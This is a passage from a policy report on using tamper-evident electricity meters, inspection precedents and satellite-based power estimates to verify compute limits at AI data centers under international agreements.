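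ERCOT's *Nodal Protocols* (2025) make the utility responsible for installing and maintaining the whole chain. ERCOT collects the data, may audit any installation, and may request a test and watch it. An inspectorate could take over ERCOT's role, but it would need more control over the meter itself. One possible division of the work is:

| Part | What it contributes | Supplier | Who calibrates or inspects it |
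|---|---|---|---|
| Current and voltage transformers | Small copies of the line's current and voltage | Utility, from a manufacturer both parties accept | Independent laboratory, with both parties watching |
| Meter | Energy in each direction | Inspectorate, after the host has examined identical units | Inspectorate, with the host watching |
| Clock | The same time at every meter | Inspectorate, as part of the meter | Inspectorate, at each remote reading |
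| Storage and signature | A lasting record that reveals later changes | Inspectorate, as part of the meter | Both parties, using the public key |
| Communication link | Prompt delivery | Host | Inspectorate, by looking for gaps |
| Seals | Evidence that someone has opened the equipment | Each party supplies its own | Each party inspects its own |

The utility would have to install the transformers because they connect directly to a high-voltage line, and fitting them may require switching that line off. The inspectorate would therefore have the least control over the first part of the chain, and every later part depends on it.

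### How accurate the reading would be

Standards bodies divide metering equipment into accuracy classes. A class 0.2 meter is accurate to within 0.2% at full load, according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. The American classes used to be in ANSI C12.20, which is now part of ANSI C12.1-2024. The international equivalent, IEC 62053-22, has classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. It covers only type tests, which show that a design can meet its class, so inspectors would still have to test each meter they installed.

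Instrument transformers have classes of their own. SASO (2018), the Saudi standards body, reproduces the limits from the American standard, IEEE C57.13:

| Equipment and class | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|
| Voltage transformer, class 0.3 | 0.3% at 90 to 110% of rated voltage |
| Current transformer, class 0.3 | 0.3% at full rated current, 0.6% at a tenth of it |
| Current transformer, class 0.15S | 0.15% from full rated current down to a twentieth of it |

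ERCOT requires class 0.2 meters and normally accepts class 0.3 transformers. If all three errors were at their limits and in the same direction, the total at 300 MW would be

(0.2% + 0.3% + 0.3%) × 300 MW = 2.4 MW.

Errors from separate devices usually cancel in part. If they are independent, engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.47%, or about 1.4 MW.

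Unlike the random errors in a zone's load forecast, this error does not shrink with time. A transformer that reads 0.2% high today will probably read 0.2% high next year. In PJM's example of a small 13 kV site, the transformers together read 0.21 to 0.27% high at a power factor of 1, depending on the current. A steady error would largely cancel when inspectors compared one month with another, so a treaty meter would measure growth more accurately than the total. Inspectors could also correct the total if they had the factory's test results for each transformer.

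Current transformers can have larger percentage errors at low loads. The one in the example carries its full 600 amps when the site draws about 340 MW. At 34 MW, its permitted error doubles to 0.6%, and below that its accuracy class sets no limit. A new campus might spend its first year below 34 MW. Class 0.15S transformers would keep their accuracy down to 17 MW, so they may be worth the extra cost at a site that plans to expand.

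Accuracy also depends on the burden, which is the electrical load that the meter and its wiring place on a transformer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *S-E-07—Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers* defines an accuracy class as holding only under "prescribed conditions of use". SASO notes that electronic meters can place a lower burden on a transformer than it was rated for, which changes the transformer's error. The laboratory should therefore test each transformer with the burden it will have at the site.

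### Why a missing meter matters more than an imprecise one

Suppose the campus has a second feed that supplies 30 MW and has no treaty meter. The site uses 330 MW, but the inspectorate records 300 MW, give or take 1.4 MW. The unmetered 30 MW is about 21 times the combined error of the first meter.

Class 0.15 transformers would reduce the combined error only from 1.4 MW to about 0.9 MW, whereas a missed feed could carry 30 MW. An inspectorate with a limited budget should therefore find and meter every supply before it pays for more accurate transformers. Inspectors should look for buried cables as well as overhead lines, since a 30 MW feed does not need transmission towers.

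Extra meters add little error. If the campus took 150 MW through each of two lines, each with an independent set of class 0.2 and 0.3 equipment, each reading would have a combined error of 0.7 MW. The two errors would partly cancel, so the error in the sum would be about 1.0 MW, less than for a single line carrying 300 MW.

### The balance that must close

At a campus with its own generators or batteries, the grid reading is only one term in a balance that has to hold for every interval:

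imports + on-site generation + battery discharge − exports − battery charging = facility load

The example below has a 300 MW load throughout, but the grid meter alone would give three very different impressions.

| | Afternoon | Evening | Grid emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 180 MW | 130 MW | 0 |
| On-site generation | 150 MW | 150 MW | 330 MW |
| Battery discharge | 0 | 20 MW | 20 MW |
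| Exports | 0 | 0 | 50 MW |
| Battery charging | 30 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Facility load | 300 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW |

Over a month, the battery's charging and discharging nearly cancel, apart from the energy lost as heat. An agreement that limited only monthly energy might not need a meter on the battery if it counted those losses as part of the site's use. A limit on peak power would need one, because a battery can charge overnight and supply power during the busiest hours.

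Inspectors can test the balance by measuring the facility load separately, with meters on the feeder to each building. The total from the buildings should equal the total from the sources, minus losses in between. ERCOT divides a transformer's losses into a constant part and a part that rises with the square of the current. If the main transformers lose a constant 0.3 MW plus 1.2 MW at full load, they lose

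0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 MW at full load, and 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.5² = 0.6 MW at half load.

These losses are as large as the metering error, so inspectors should calculate them rather than treat them as noise. If the source meters and the building meters each have a combined error of 1.4 MW, the difference between the two totals is uncertain by about 2 MW. An unmetered 30 MW feed into one of these buildings would make the buildings appear to use 30 MW more than the sources supplied, which would be obvious.

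The two totals can also match when something is missing. If an unmetered feed supplied an unmetered building, neither total would include that power. Comparing the totals tests only the equipment that inspectors know about, and they would have to examine the site to find the rest.

### Where the meters must stand

| Campus | Meters needed | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-fed | Every grid connection, including spare ones, with a record of when backup generators run | A second feed, or long periods on backup power |
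| Mixed | The same, plus every power plant, battery and branch to another customer | Most of the load, if generation offsets it |
| Islanded | Every generator or the busbar they share, every battery, and the feeder to each building | An extra generator, or a cable from a neighboring site |

Backup generators are the difficult part of metering a grid-fed campus. Figures for AVAIO's diesel engines in Mississippi suggest that routine testing would add only about 1% to the site's power use, so a sealed counter that recorded each engine's running hours would probably be enough. Inspectors could investigate if the hours rose.

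At a mixed campus, commercial meters may be in the wrong places for an inspectorate. ERCOT allows some sites to subtract their load from their generation and settle only the difference. An inspectorate needs both figures, so it would have to put meters on the generators or on the load as well as at the grid connection. This is practical, since the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a rule in June 2024 that lets power plant owners have a load behind their grid connection metered separately.

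Some of ERCOT's other rules would suit an agreement. A load in this netting arrangement may connect to the grid only through the metered points, with an exception for up to 500 kW of auxiliary equipment during emergencies and maintenance. ERCOT also keeps diagrams that mark every settlement meter in switchyards where several loads and generators connect. A treaty could require a similar diagram for each declared campus.

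Sometimes there is no practical place for a meter. Certain grid batteries, for example, have cooling and control equipment that engineers cannot meter separately. ERCOT lets the owner calculate this equipment's power use from its own sensors, but a company officer must vouch for the method every year and an independent engineer must confirm that the result is not too low. An agreement could allow similar estimates for small loads, but it should not allow them for a whole building.

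Islanded campuses may also escape much of the usual regulation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) describes a 2025 West Virginia law that lets data centers of 90 MW or more run independent microgrids exempt from state utility regulation. The treaty meters might then be the only electricity meters outside the operator's control. Inspectors could compare the meters' readings with the plant's fuel use as a partly independent check.

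Meters on building feeders reveal more about how a company runs its site than a grid meter does, so the parties would have to agree on who may see those readings.

### Protection against tampering

A treaty meter's record could be false in four broad ways. The equipment could receive the wrong inputs, someone could alter the meter, someone could change the data afterwards, or power could reach the site without passing through the meter.

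| Failure | Main protections | What they leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Seals on wiring and test switches, a second set of transformers, surprise calibration | Whether both sets share an error |
| Altered device | Joint examination of identical meters, duplicate meters, a log of changes | Whether a hidden change dates from manufacture |
| Altered data | Signed and numbered readings, copies held by both parties | Whether the original reading was correct |
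| Bypassed supply | Design checks, site inspections, the energy balance | Whether the site has a part that inspectors have not found |

Duplicate meters are common in commercial metering. ERCOT requires a backup meter of the same quality at power plants and wherever power can flow both ways. If both meters use the same instrument transformers, any error in the transformers will affect both readings. The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017), which covers metering on private networks, allows the check meter to have its own current transformers. A treaty should require this at large sites. The inspectorate could also buy the two sets of transformers from different manufacturers.

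Engineers already compare duplicate voltage transformers in this way. One common type, which uses capacitors, can drift with age, and ERCOT requires accuracy tests about every five years. ERCOT's draft *TSP and DSP Testing Requirements for EPS Metering Facilities* (2025) would let utilities skip these tests for 15 years if they monitored the voltages instead. Two transformers on the same wire would have to agree to within 0.6%. At 300 MW, 0.6% is 1.8 MW, so even this loose comparison would catch an error far smaller than a missing 30 MW feed.

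By contrast, ERCOT requires no regular tests of conventional magnetic transformers, because their accuracy rarely changes. That is reasonable if the only concern is wear, but less so for a treaty, since a stable transformer can be wrong from the day it is installed. The laboratory test before installation is therefore important, and inspectors should seal each transformer's connections as soon as it is in place. If the host's grid company shared readings from the far end of the line, inspectors could also compare them with the meter's, using the state estimation described earlier.

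The meter's log is another protection. ERCOT's meters record changes to their settings or clock, power losses, voltage that falls too low on a wire, and the start and end of test mode. In test mode a meter stops counting normal use, so that test signals do not end up on a bill. A treaty meter should sign its log along with its readings, and the duplicate meter should keep counting during a test.

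ERCOT's utilities test each meter once a year, in the same month as the year before. A fixed schedule is convenient for finding ordinary faults, but it gives a dishonest host plenty of notice. Inspectors could instead arrive unannounced with their own reference meter. If they came on four random days a year, the chance that at least one visit would fall within a 90-day period of tampering is

1 − (1 − 90 ÷ 365)⁴ ≈ 68%.

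For a 30-day period the chance falls to about 29%. A facility could also hide less energy in a short period, and the inspectors could still examine the seals, the log and the duplicate meter when they arrived.

Design checks are the main protection against power that bypasses the meters. Before the meters go in, inspectors would compare the site's electrical diagram with its actual lines, transformers and switchgear. They would also check both against the operator's original application to the utility, and repeat these checks whenever the operator added a building.

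### What is available and what is untested

An inspectorate could buy most of the chain today. Class 0.2 meters, class 0.3 transformers, satellite clocks, numbered seals and remote reading are all standard products. Meters that sign their readings are also sold, though they are more common at low voltage. In Germany, many public charging stations for electric cars sign their readings so that drivers can verify their bills. A manufacturer could build the same function into a substation meter or put it in a sealed box beside an existing one. The box would be easier but would leave a short cable carrying unsigned data.

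The main uncertainty is how well this equipment would resist tampering by a government. Commercial meters have long coped with weather, worn parts and dishonest customers, but a host state might control the utility, the substation's staff and perhaps the factory that made the transformers, and it could spend years preparing to tamper with the meter. The accuracy standards do not test for this, so a class 0.2 certificate is not evidence that such tampering would be detected. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals and tamper-resistant instruments in other countries for decades, but those instruments do not measure power at a substation.

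A host would also worry that a foreign device in a high-voltage substation might collect more than the agreement allowed or give an attacker a way into the grid's control systems. The meter's link should therefore only send data out, and the meter should have no connection to the equipment that controls the circuit breakers. To address both parties' suspicions about the hardware, the inspectorate could order ten identical meters. Each party would choose three at random to take apart, and the remaining four would go to the site.

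The two governments could test the arrangement before signing anything. A company could volunteer one campus in each country, where a team of specialists with full access would try to falsify the record while a second team, unaware of their plans, read the meters. The trial should last at least a year so that it includes maintenance, a power failure and some new construction. People have legitimate reasons to open cabinets and change connections at these times, and inspectors would have to learn to tell that work from tampering.

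## Inspection precedents and the terms of access

Engineers could build a treaty meter mostly from parts on sale today. Whether a government would let foreigners read one depends on what the readings reveal and what the government gets in return. Researchers who study AI agreements have written little about meters at substations, but arms inspectors have decades of experience with instruments inside rival states, including under some arrangements that broke down.

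### Where power fits in plans for AI agreements

Most of these plans use electricity to look for data centers that a state has not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the national technical means, which a government can use without the other side's permission. The government could steal grid data or place devices that measure grid activity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn that coarse readings may catch only large violations, and that a state could hide a data center's demand by building it inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart also treat analysis of the power grid as a job for intelligence agencies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds power monitoring in five, always as a way to detect hidden capacity.

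Some plans also measure power at sites that inspectors already know about. Scher and Thiergart propose temporary code access, which would let inspectors record the power draw of permitted work and compare later readings with it. They think this could be ready in under two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to work alone if the others fail. In the third, trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work, and sensors in the data center, such as power meters, help check that this work accounts for all the computing done there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) relies mainly on secure hardware that records what passes between groups of chips, with power readings as one of several extra checks against tampering.

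None of these five reports bases verification on a meter at the substation, and Baker and colleagues list the design of suitable sensors as an open problem. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham gave a fuller specification in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They propose a tamper-evident meter that the inspecting side owns and installs at the input to a rack or to the whole facility. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because the power used in training rises and falls about once a second. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

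The simulated meter had random errors of about 0.5%, which hardly mattered. Ordinary metering equipment is therefore probably accurate enough, but a billing meter that stores a total every 15 minutes averages over a period 1,800 times too long. The method still needs a test on a real data center. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same three authors, finds that even a perfect, trusted meter only weakly limits the amount of hidden computation unless inspectors have other checks.

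### Reactor power monitors and the missing recordings in Iran

The closest precedent for a treaty meter is a device that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attaches to research reactors. Inspectors want to know how much plutonium a reactor could have made, which depends on how much heat it has produced. The monitor measures the flow of cooling water and its temperature on the way in and out:

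thermal power = water flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If 500 kg of water a second warms by 12°C, the reactor's power is

500 kg/s × 4.18 kJ per kg per °C × 12°C ≈ 25,000 kW, or 25 MW.

The IAEA pays most attention to research reactors above about this size. One that burns natural uranium makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so in a year at 25 MW it could make

25 MW × 365 days × 0.9 g ≈ 8.2 kg.

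The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, is 8 kg. Inspectors can use a reactor's power monitor, like an electricity meter, to put a limit on what the facility could have done, but not to tell what its operators were working on. They compare the monitor's record with the operator's logbook and with their own checks of the fuel.

The IAEA normally owns its unattended instruments. It puts the electronics and data storage in sealed cabinets that reveal tampering, and newer systems digitally sign each record. Sometimes the IAEA and the operator share a sensor to save money or space. The IAEA then needs a way to confirm that the signal reaching its recorder is genuine. Connecting a treaty meter to transformers supplied by the host's utility creates the same problem.

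These protections did not help when a government withheld the data. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA some of the access it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement, cameras at several sites continued to record, but Iran kept the recordings and would release them only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June, an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. It destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there, and the agency could not recover that camera's recordings. A year later, Iran removed 27 cameras from its nuclear sites. The IAEA concluded that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made.

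A digital signature can prove that a recording is genuine only if the inspectors have the recording. A treaty meter should therefore send its readings out of the country continuously, even if the parties agree that nobody may open them for several months.

### Siberian reactors that could not close

The United States and Russia signed an agreement on their plutonium-production reactors in 1997. It covered 14 American reactors, all already closed, and 13 Russian ones, three of which were still running. Teams from each country visited the other's closed reactors, where seals helped to show whether anyone had restarted them. Russia had promised not to use new plutonium from its three running reactors in weapons, and American monitors had access to the stores of it.

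Inspectors can check a closed reactor fairly easily, because any sign of operation is a violation. The three running reactors were harder to deal with because they supplied heat and electricity to the Siberian cities of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, so Russia could not simply turn them off. The two governments originally planned to convert them by 2000 so that they would no longer make weapons-grade plutonium. They later abandoned the conversion, and the United States helped pay for coal-fired plants to replace the reactors. The last one closed in 2010.

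AI data centers present a similar choice between closing a campus and letting it keep running. If it closed, inspectors would only need to check that its metered power stayed near zero, with an allowance for lighting and security. If it kept running for hospitals, banks and ordinary internet users, inspectors would have to judge how much power was too much, and the host would have a good reason to refuse to switch it off during a dispute.

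### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. From the outside, a closed canister leaving the factory could have contained either missile.

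The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and monitor its gate around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter, measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile and look inside a limited number of canisters each year, but they could not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

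The Americans owned much of the equipment at Votkinsk, and the Soviets could examine it when it arrived. Authentication depended mainly on people. Inspectors took measurements in front of Soviet escorts, and both sides signed the results. If an inspector wanted a photograph, the escort took it with an instant camera that made a print for each side.

The main dispute was over CargoScan, an American X-ray machine for examining missiles inside their canisters. The Soviets accepted that the machine could check the dimensions of a missile's second stage but worried that it might reveal more. The two governments did not complete their detailed rules for equipment and procedures until December 1989, nearly 19 months after the treaty took effect. In March 1990 the factory shipped a few missiles without letting the Americans scan them, because the two sides disagreed about how the machine should operate.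 They soon settled the disagreement, and the monitoring continued until 2001.

Electricity meters at the edge of a campus would work like the inspectors at the gate, checking what crosses the boundary without examining what is inside. The inspectors could walk the perimeter because a second gate would have made monitoring the first one useless. A treaty on AI would need to grant a similar right to look for extra power lines that bypass the meters. The parties should settle the meters' technical rules before the treaty takes effect, because an AI company could add several buildings in 19 months.

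Harack and colleagues find the INF case encouraging. They think inspectors in a data center would see little beyond the layout, equipment and connections they came to check. That is probably true of a visit, but a meter stays for years, and its record can reveal patterns that no visitor would notice.

### How much should a reading reveal?

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed that fine-grained power data can reliably identify the work being done, at least for one chip. Harack and colleagues had earlier written that even data from inside a data center could not do this. Kimpson clamped a probe to a GPU's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A model fitted only to recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. When training alternated with permitted work, the model detected all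 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

That probe took about 200,000 readings a second from a single GPU. A meter at the point of interconnection measures the combined power of tens of thousands of chips and their cooling, so it would reveal much less about each chip. But Kimpson's experiment shows why a government might refuse to have fast sensors near its chips. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that 1,000 power readings a second from a GPU can leak the data it is processing, even when the chip's own security features are on. They consider such leaks infeasible with aggregated data. They also note that precisely timed measurements could help locate a military computer if several sensors picked up the same sharp signal.

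Slow readings can be sensitive too. If an intelligence agency's data center doubled its demand one night, a rival might guess that an operation was under way. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment where they can, so that inspectors can visit the data centers without going near the equipment. That won't help if the data center's own computers do the secret work, and a state might insist on excluding such a site or allowing only very coarse readings from it.

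#### Reporting intervals

Suppose a site normally draws 150 MW but runs at 300 MW for one full day in a 30-day month. The monthly average is

(29 × 150 + 1 × 300) ÷ 30 = 155 MW,

which looks like ordinary variation. Shorter intervals reveal the extra day but also more about the site:

| Interval | Highest average in the report | Figures per year | What else a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
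| Month | 155 MW | 12 | How fast the site is growing |
| Week | 171 MW | 52 | Long outages and busy periods |
| Day | 300 MW | 365 | The dates of outages and sudden surges |
| 15 minutes | 300 MW | 35,040 | When large jobs start and stop |
| Half a second | At least 300 MW | About 63 million | Signs of the kind of computing |

The right interval depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits monthly energy, a monthly total is enough. If it limits peak power, the meter must measure at short intervals, but the inspectorate doesn't need every reading. The meter could measure every 15 minutes and report two figures a month, the total energy and the highest 15-minute average. The inspectorate would then learn that the site had reached, say, 300 MW, but not on which day. An agreement that banned training would need half-second readings, and few governments would hand those over in full.

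#### Delayed release

A delay protects information that loses its value quickly, such as a surge before a military operation. It does little for a company that wants to hide how fast it is expanding, because a figure three months old still shows most of the growth. It also gives a violator time. A site that doubled its draw from 150 to 300 MW at the start of a 90-day delay would use an extra

150 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 324,000 MWh

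before the first reading arrived, about 30% of what the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example uses in a year.

Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, which could protect delayed readings from later changes. The meter would calculate a short code from each day's readings and send only the code. If the host later released different readings, they would not match the code. The host could still refuse to release any readings, as Iran did. It is safer to give the inspectorate an encrypted copy of the readings at once and leave the key with a third country that both sides trust.

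The parties could also agree to open only a random sample of days. If a site exceeded its limit on three days out of 90 and the inspectorate opened nine days at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three would be

1 − (81 × 80 × 79) ÷ (90 × 89 × 88) ≈ 27%.

Sampling is therefore good at finding long violations and poor at finding short ones.

#### Reporting only whether a limit was exceeded

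The most private option is a meter that shows only yes or no. Nuclear experts developed this idea in the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA started in 1996. They wanted the IAEA to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning the weapons' designs. They designed an information barrier, a sealed device that would measure the plutonium in detail, compare the result with agreed limits and show only a green or red light. Engineers built working prototypes, but the initiative ended in 2002 without putting any material under inspection.

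A power meter could do the same with far simpler measurements. It would need a margin for error. With the 0.47% combined error calculated earlier for a set of metering equipment, a 200 MW limit is uncertain by about 0.9 MW, so the alarm might go off at 202 MW. The limit would also have to be fixed. If inspectors could change it whenever they liked, they could ask whether the site was above 150 MW, then above 225 MW or 75 MW, and so on. Eight such questions would narrow a range of 300 MW to

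300 ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 1.2 MW,

which is nearly as good as reading the meter.

If the sealed device reported only a yes or no, inspectors would lose the figures they need to compare the supply with the load of each building. The device would have to make that comparison itself and report whether the two totals agreed, so both sides would have to trust its software as well as its sensors.

Combining these methods would probably be the best compromise for most sites. The meter would send an alarm as soon as a limit was exceeded, report the energy total and the peak every month, and store the detailed readings in encrypted form. Ordinary operation would stay fairly private, because the inspectorate could open the detailed readings only for the days around an alarm.

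### Facilities that nobody declares

Even perfect meters at every declared campus would not measure the power used at a secret one. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, and they argue for this in full in an appendix called "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers".

The paper considers whether a government could hide a large training run by splitting it across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100 chips each would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip site. Each would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW when the paper was written. Splitting the work might cost 30% more, but a government determined to cheat could afford that. It could also use generators that don't appear in utility records. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds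 of megawatts.

Chips also do more work per watt every year, by a factor of 1.6 according to the estimate Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, the work of a 6 MW site would need only about 1.5 MW after three years. Each newer chip draws more power, so 5,000 of NVIDIA's latest would need 13 to 16 MW by the figures given earlier. But a cheating state would need far fewer of them to do the same work.

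Scher and Thiergart also think it is better to count chips than data centers. Most data centers have few AI chips, and some run a government's classified networks, so a rule that opened every medium-sized one to inspectors would cause many disputes for little benefit. The chips come from fewer than 20 advanced factories, where inspectors could count them before anyone could hide them. Scher and Thiergart still want governments to monitor data centers, and they think detection may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

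I find this argument convincing for small sites. It is weaker for large ones, where electricity use can make hiding much more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100s, which they put at 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to conceal them. They cite a program that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

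Grid records become less useful below about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power. Inspectors would need the utilities' cooperation to search the records, and a state that owns the grid company could remove its secret site from them. It would also have to make the remaining readings add up and hide the substation from satellites.

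Iraq did something like this at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where it built a plant to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, which use a great deal of power. David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, later wrote that the site had no obvious electricity supply because buried cables brought the power from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. The substation's capacity was about what the 100,000-chip site would need. Foreign intelligence agencies had overlooked the plant before the war, but inspectors identified it within months once they could visit suspicious places and question the people who worked there.

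A modern AI site of that size may be harder to conceal, because it would need thousands of tons of cooling equipment as well as power. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s but do not rule it out. They cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have known owners, and expect that a thorough search would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1,500 MW.

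Splitting the chips among small sites makes each one harder to see, but it also creates more places where something can go wrong. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each site had a 1% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of the 20 would be only 18%. The chances may not be independent, since a good concealment method could protect all 20 sites, or a single defector could expose them all.

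#### Turning a suspicion into an inspection

Harack and colleagues suggest checking a state's list of data centers against coarse information about its grid. Detailed grid maps are sensitive, so a secure computer could compare the host's records with the inspecting state's intelligence and reveal only the mismatches. They acknowledge that the host might still discover what the inspecting state's spies knew, or that the inspecting state might shape its questions to map the grid.

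A mismatch would justify a challenge inspection, in which one party asks to see a particular site at short notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would use unusual power use as grounds for a visit, since anyone who walks into a large data center can tell what it is. Its drafters also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips and their servers draw about 20 kW, so electricity data could not help find the smallest sites the draft covers.

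The INF Treaty did not allow challenge inspections of undeclared places. American officials had proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" but withdrew the idea in 1987, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American bases and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention does allow challenge inspections. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and must let it into the site within 108 hours of arrival. The host can protect secrets by covering equipment and limiting which rooms the inspectors enter.

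In those 120 hours, the host could erase data or remove a few racks. To empty the 100,000-chip site, the host would have to remove 12,500 servers, or 104 an hour, and load about 1,600 metric tons onto trucks, probably in view of satellites. The host would also leave behind an expensive substation and cooling plant with no obvious use. A site with 5,000 chips has only 625 servers, and a well-prepared crew could clear it in a day or two.

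The greater difficulty is political. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, perhaps because a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and invites a request in return. A state can also refuse an inspection. In 1992, the IAEA's samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites in February 1993, using American satellite images as evidence. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

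Inspectors never saw the two sites, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal a violation, so that the accuser does not have to prove what is inside the building. For electricity, the parties could agree in advance on what triggers a visit. For example, any unexplained load above 10 MW could entitle the other side to one, unless the host showed that the power went to a steelworks.

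## Checking the sources against one another

An unexplained load above 10 MW can trigger an inspection only if someone can show that it exists. Without a meter on the site, an analyst has to combine records that each provide part of the evidence. Researchers outside government already do this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites, and Epoch AI now has estimates for 96 sites around the world, with a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, including cooling and electrical losses.

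### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports and company announcements, then looks for them in satellite images. An AI data center usually has cooling units on its roof or around its walls, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, a combination rarely found at a warehouse or factory.

The power estimate comes mainly from the cooling, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the owner has to install enough equipment to remove it. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

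IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, so using 1.4 instead of 1.2 can raise the total by 17%.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, and by the industry's usual conversion (3 gallons a minute per ton of cooling, and 4.396 kW per ton) that is

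144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW.

The match is very close, but it tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity. The overhead and the PUE are still assumptions.

Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had some other reference, such as a figure based on the number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. A more cautious analysis found that 80% of estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 300 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 214 and 420 MW.

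Misidentified equipment can cause a larger error. The model's estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin was unrealistic for the building's size, and Epoch AI later learned that the supposed cooling towers were air-cooled condensers. The model also can't estimate the power use of Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

Permits and company documents help to catch such mistakes, but Epoch AI warns that the backup generators listed in an air permit are becoming a poorer guide to power demand at the largest AI sites, which increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak demand. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

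All these figures describe capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, so a 300 MW site would typically average 180 to 240 MW. An image may show that fans are turning, but not how hard the computers are working. Thermal images may help with this. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5-meter-resolution image in which the satellite company SatVu could see which parts of a cryptocurrency mine were active. SatVu, which sells such images, did not convert the heat into megawatts.

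### How much of China the method covers

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the sites are American. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the 60 or so largest in July 2026. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online map that uses Epoch AI's data, later counted three Chinese sites out of 86, and attributes the low number to what open sources can verify. The count is not a reliable measure of how much China has built.

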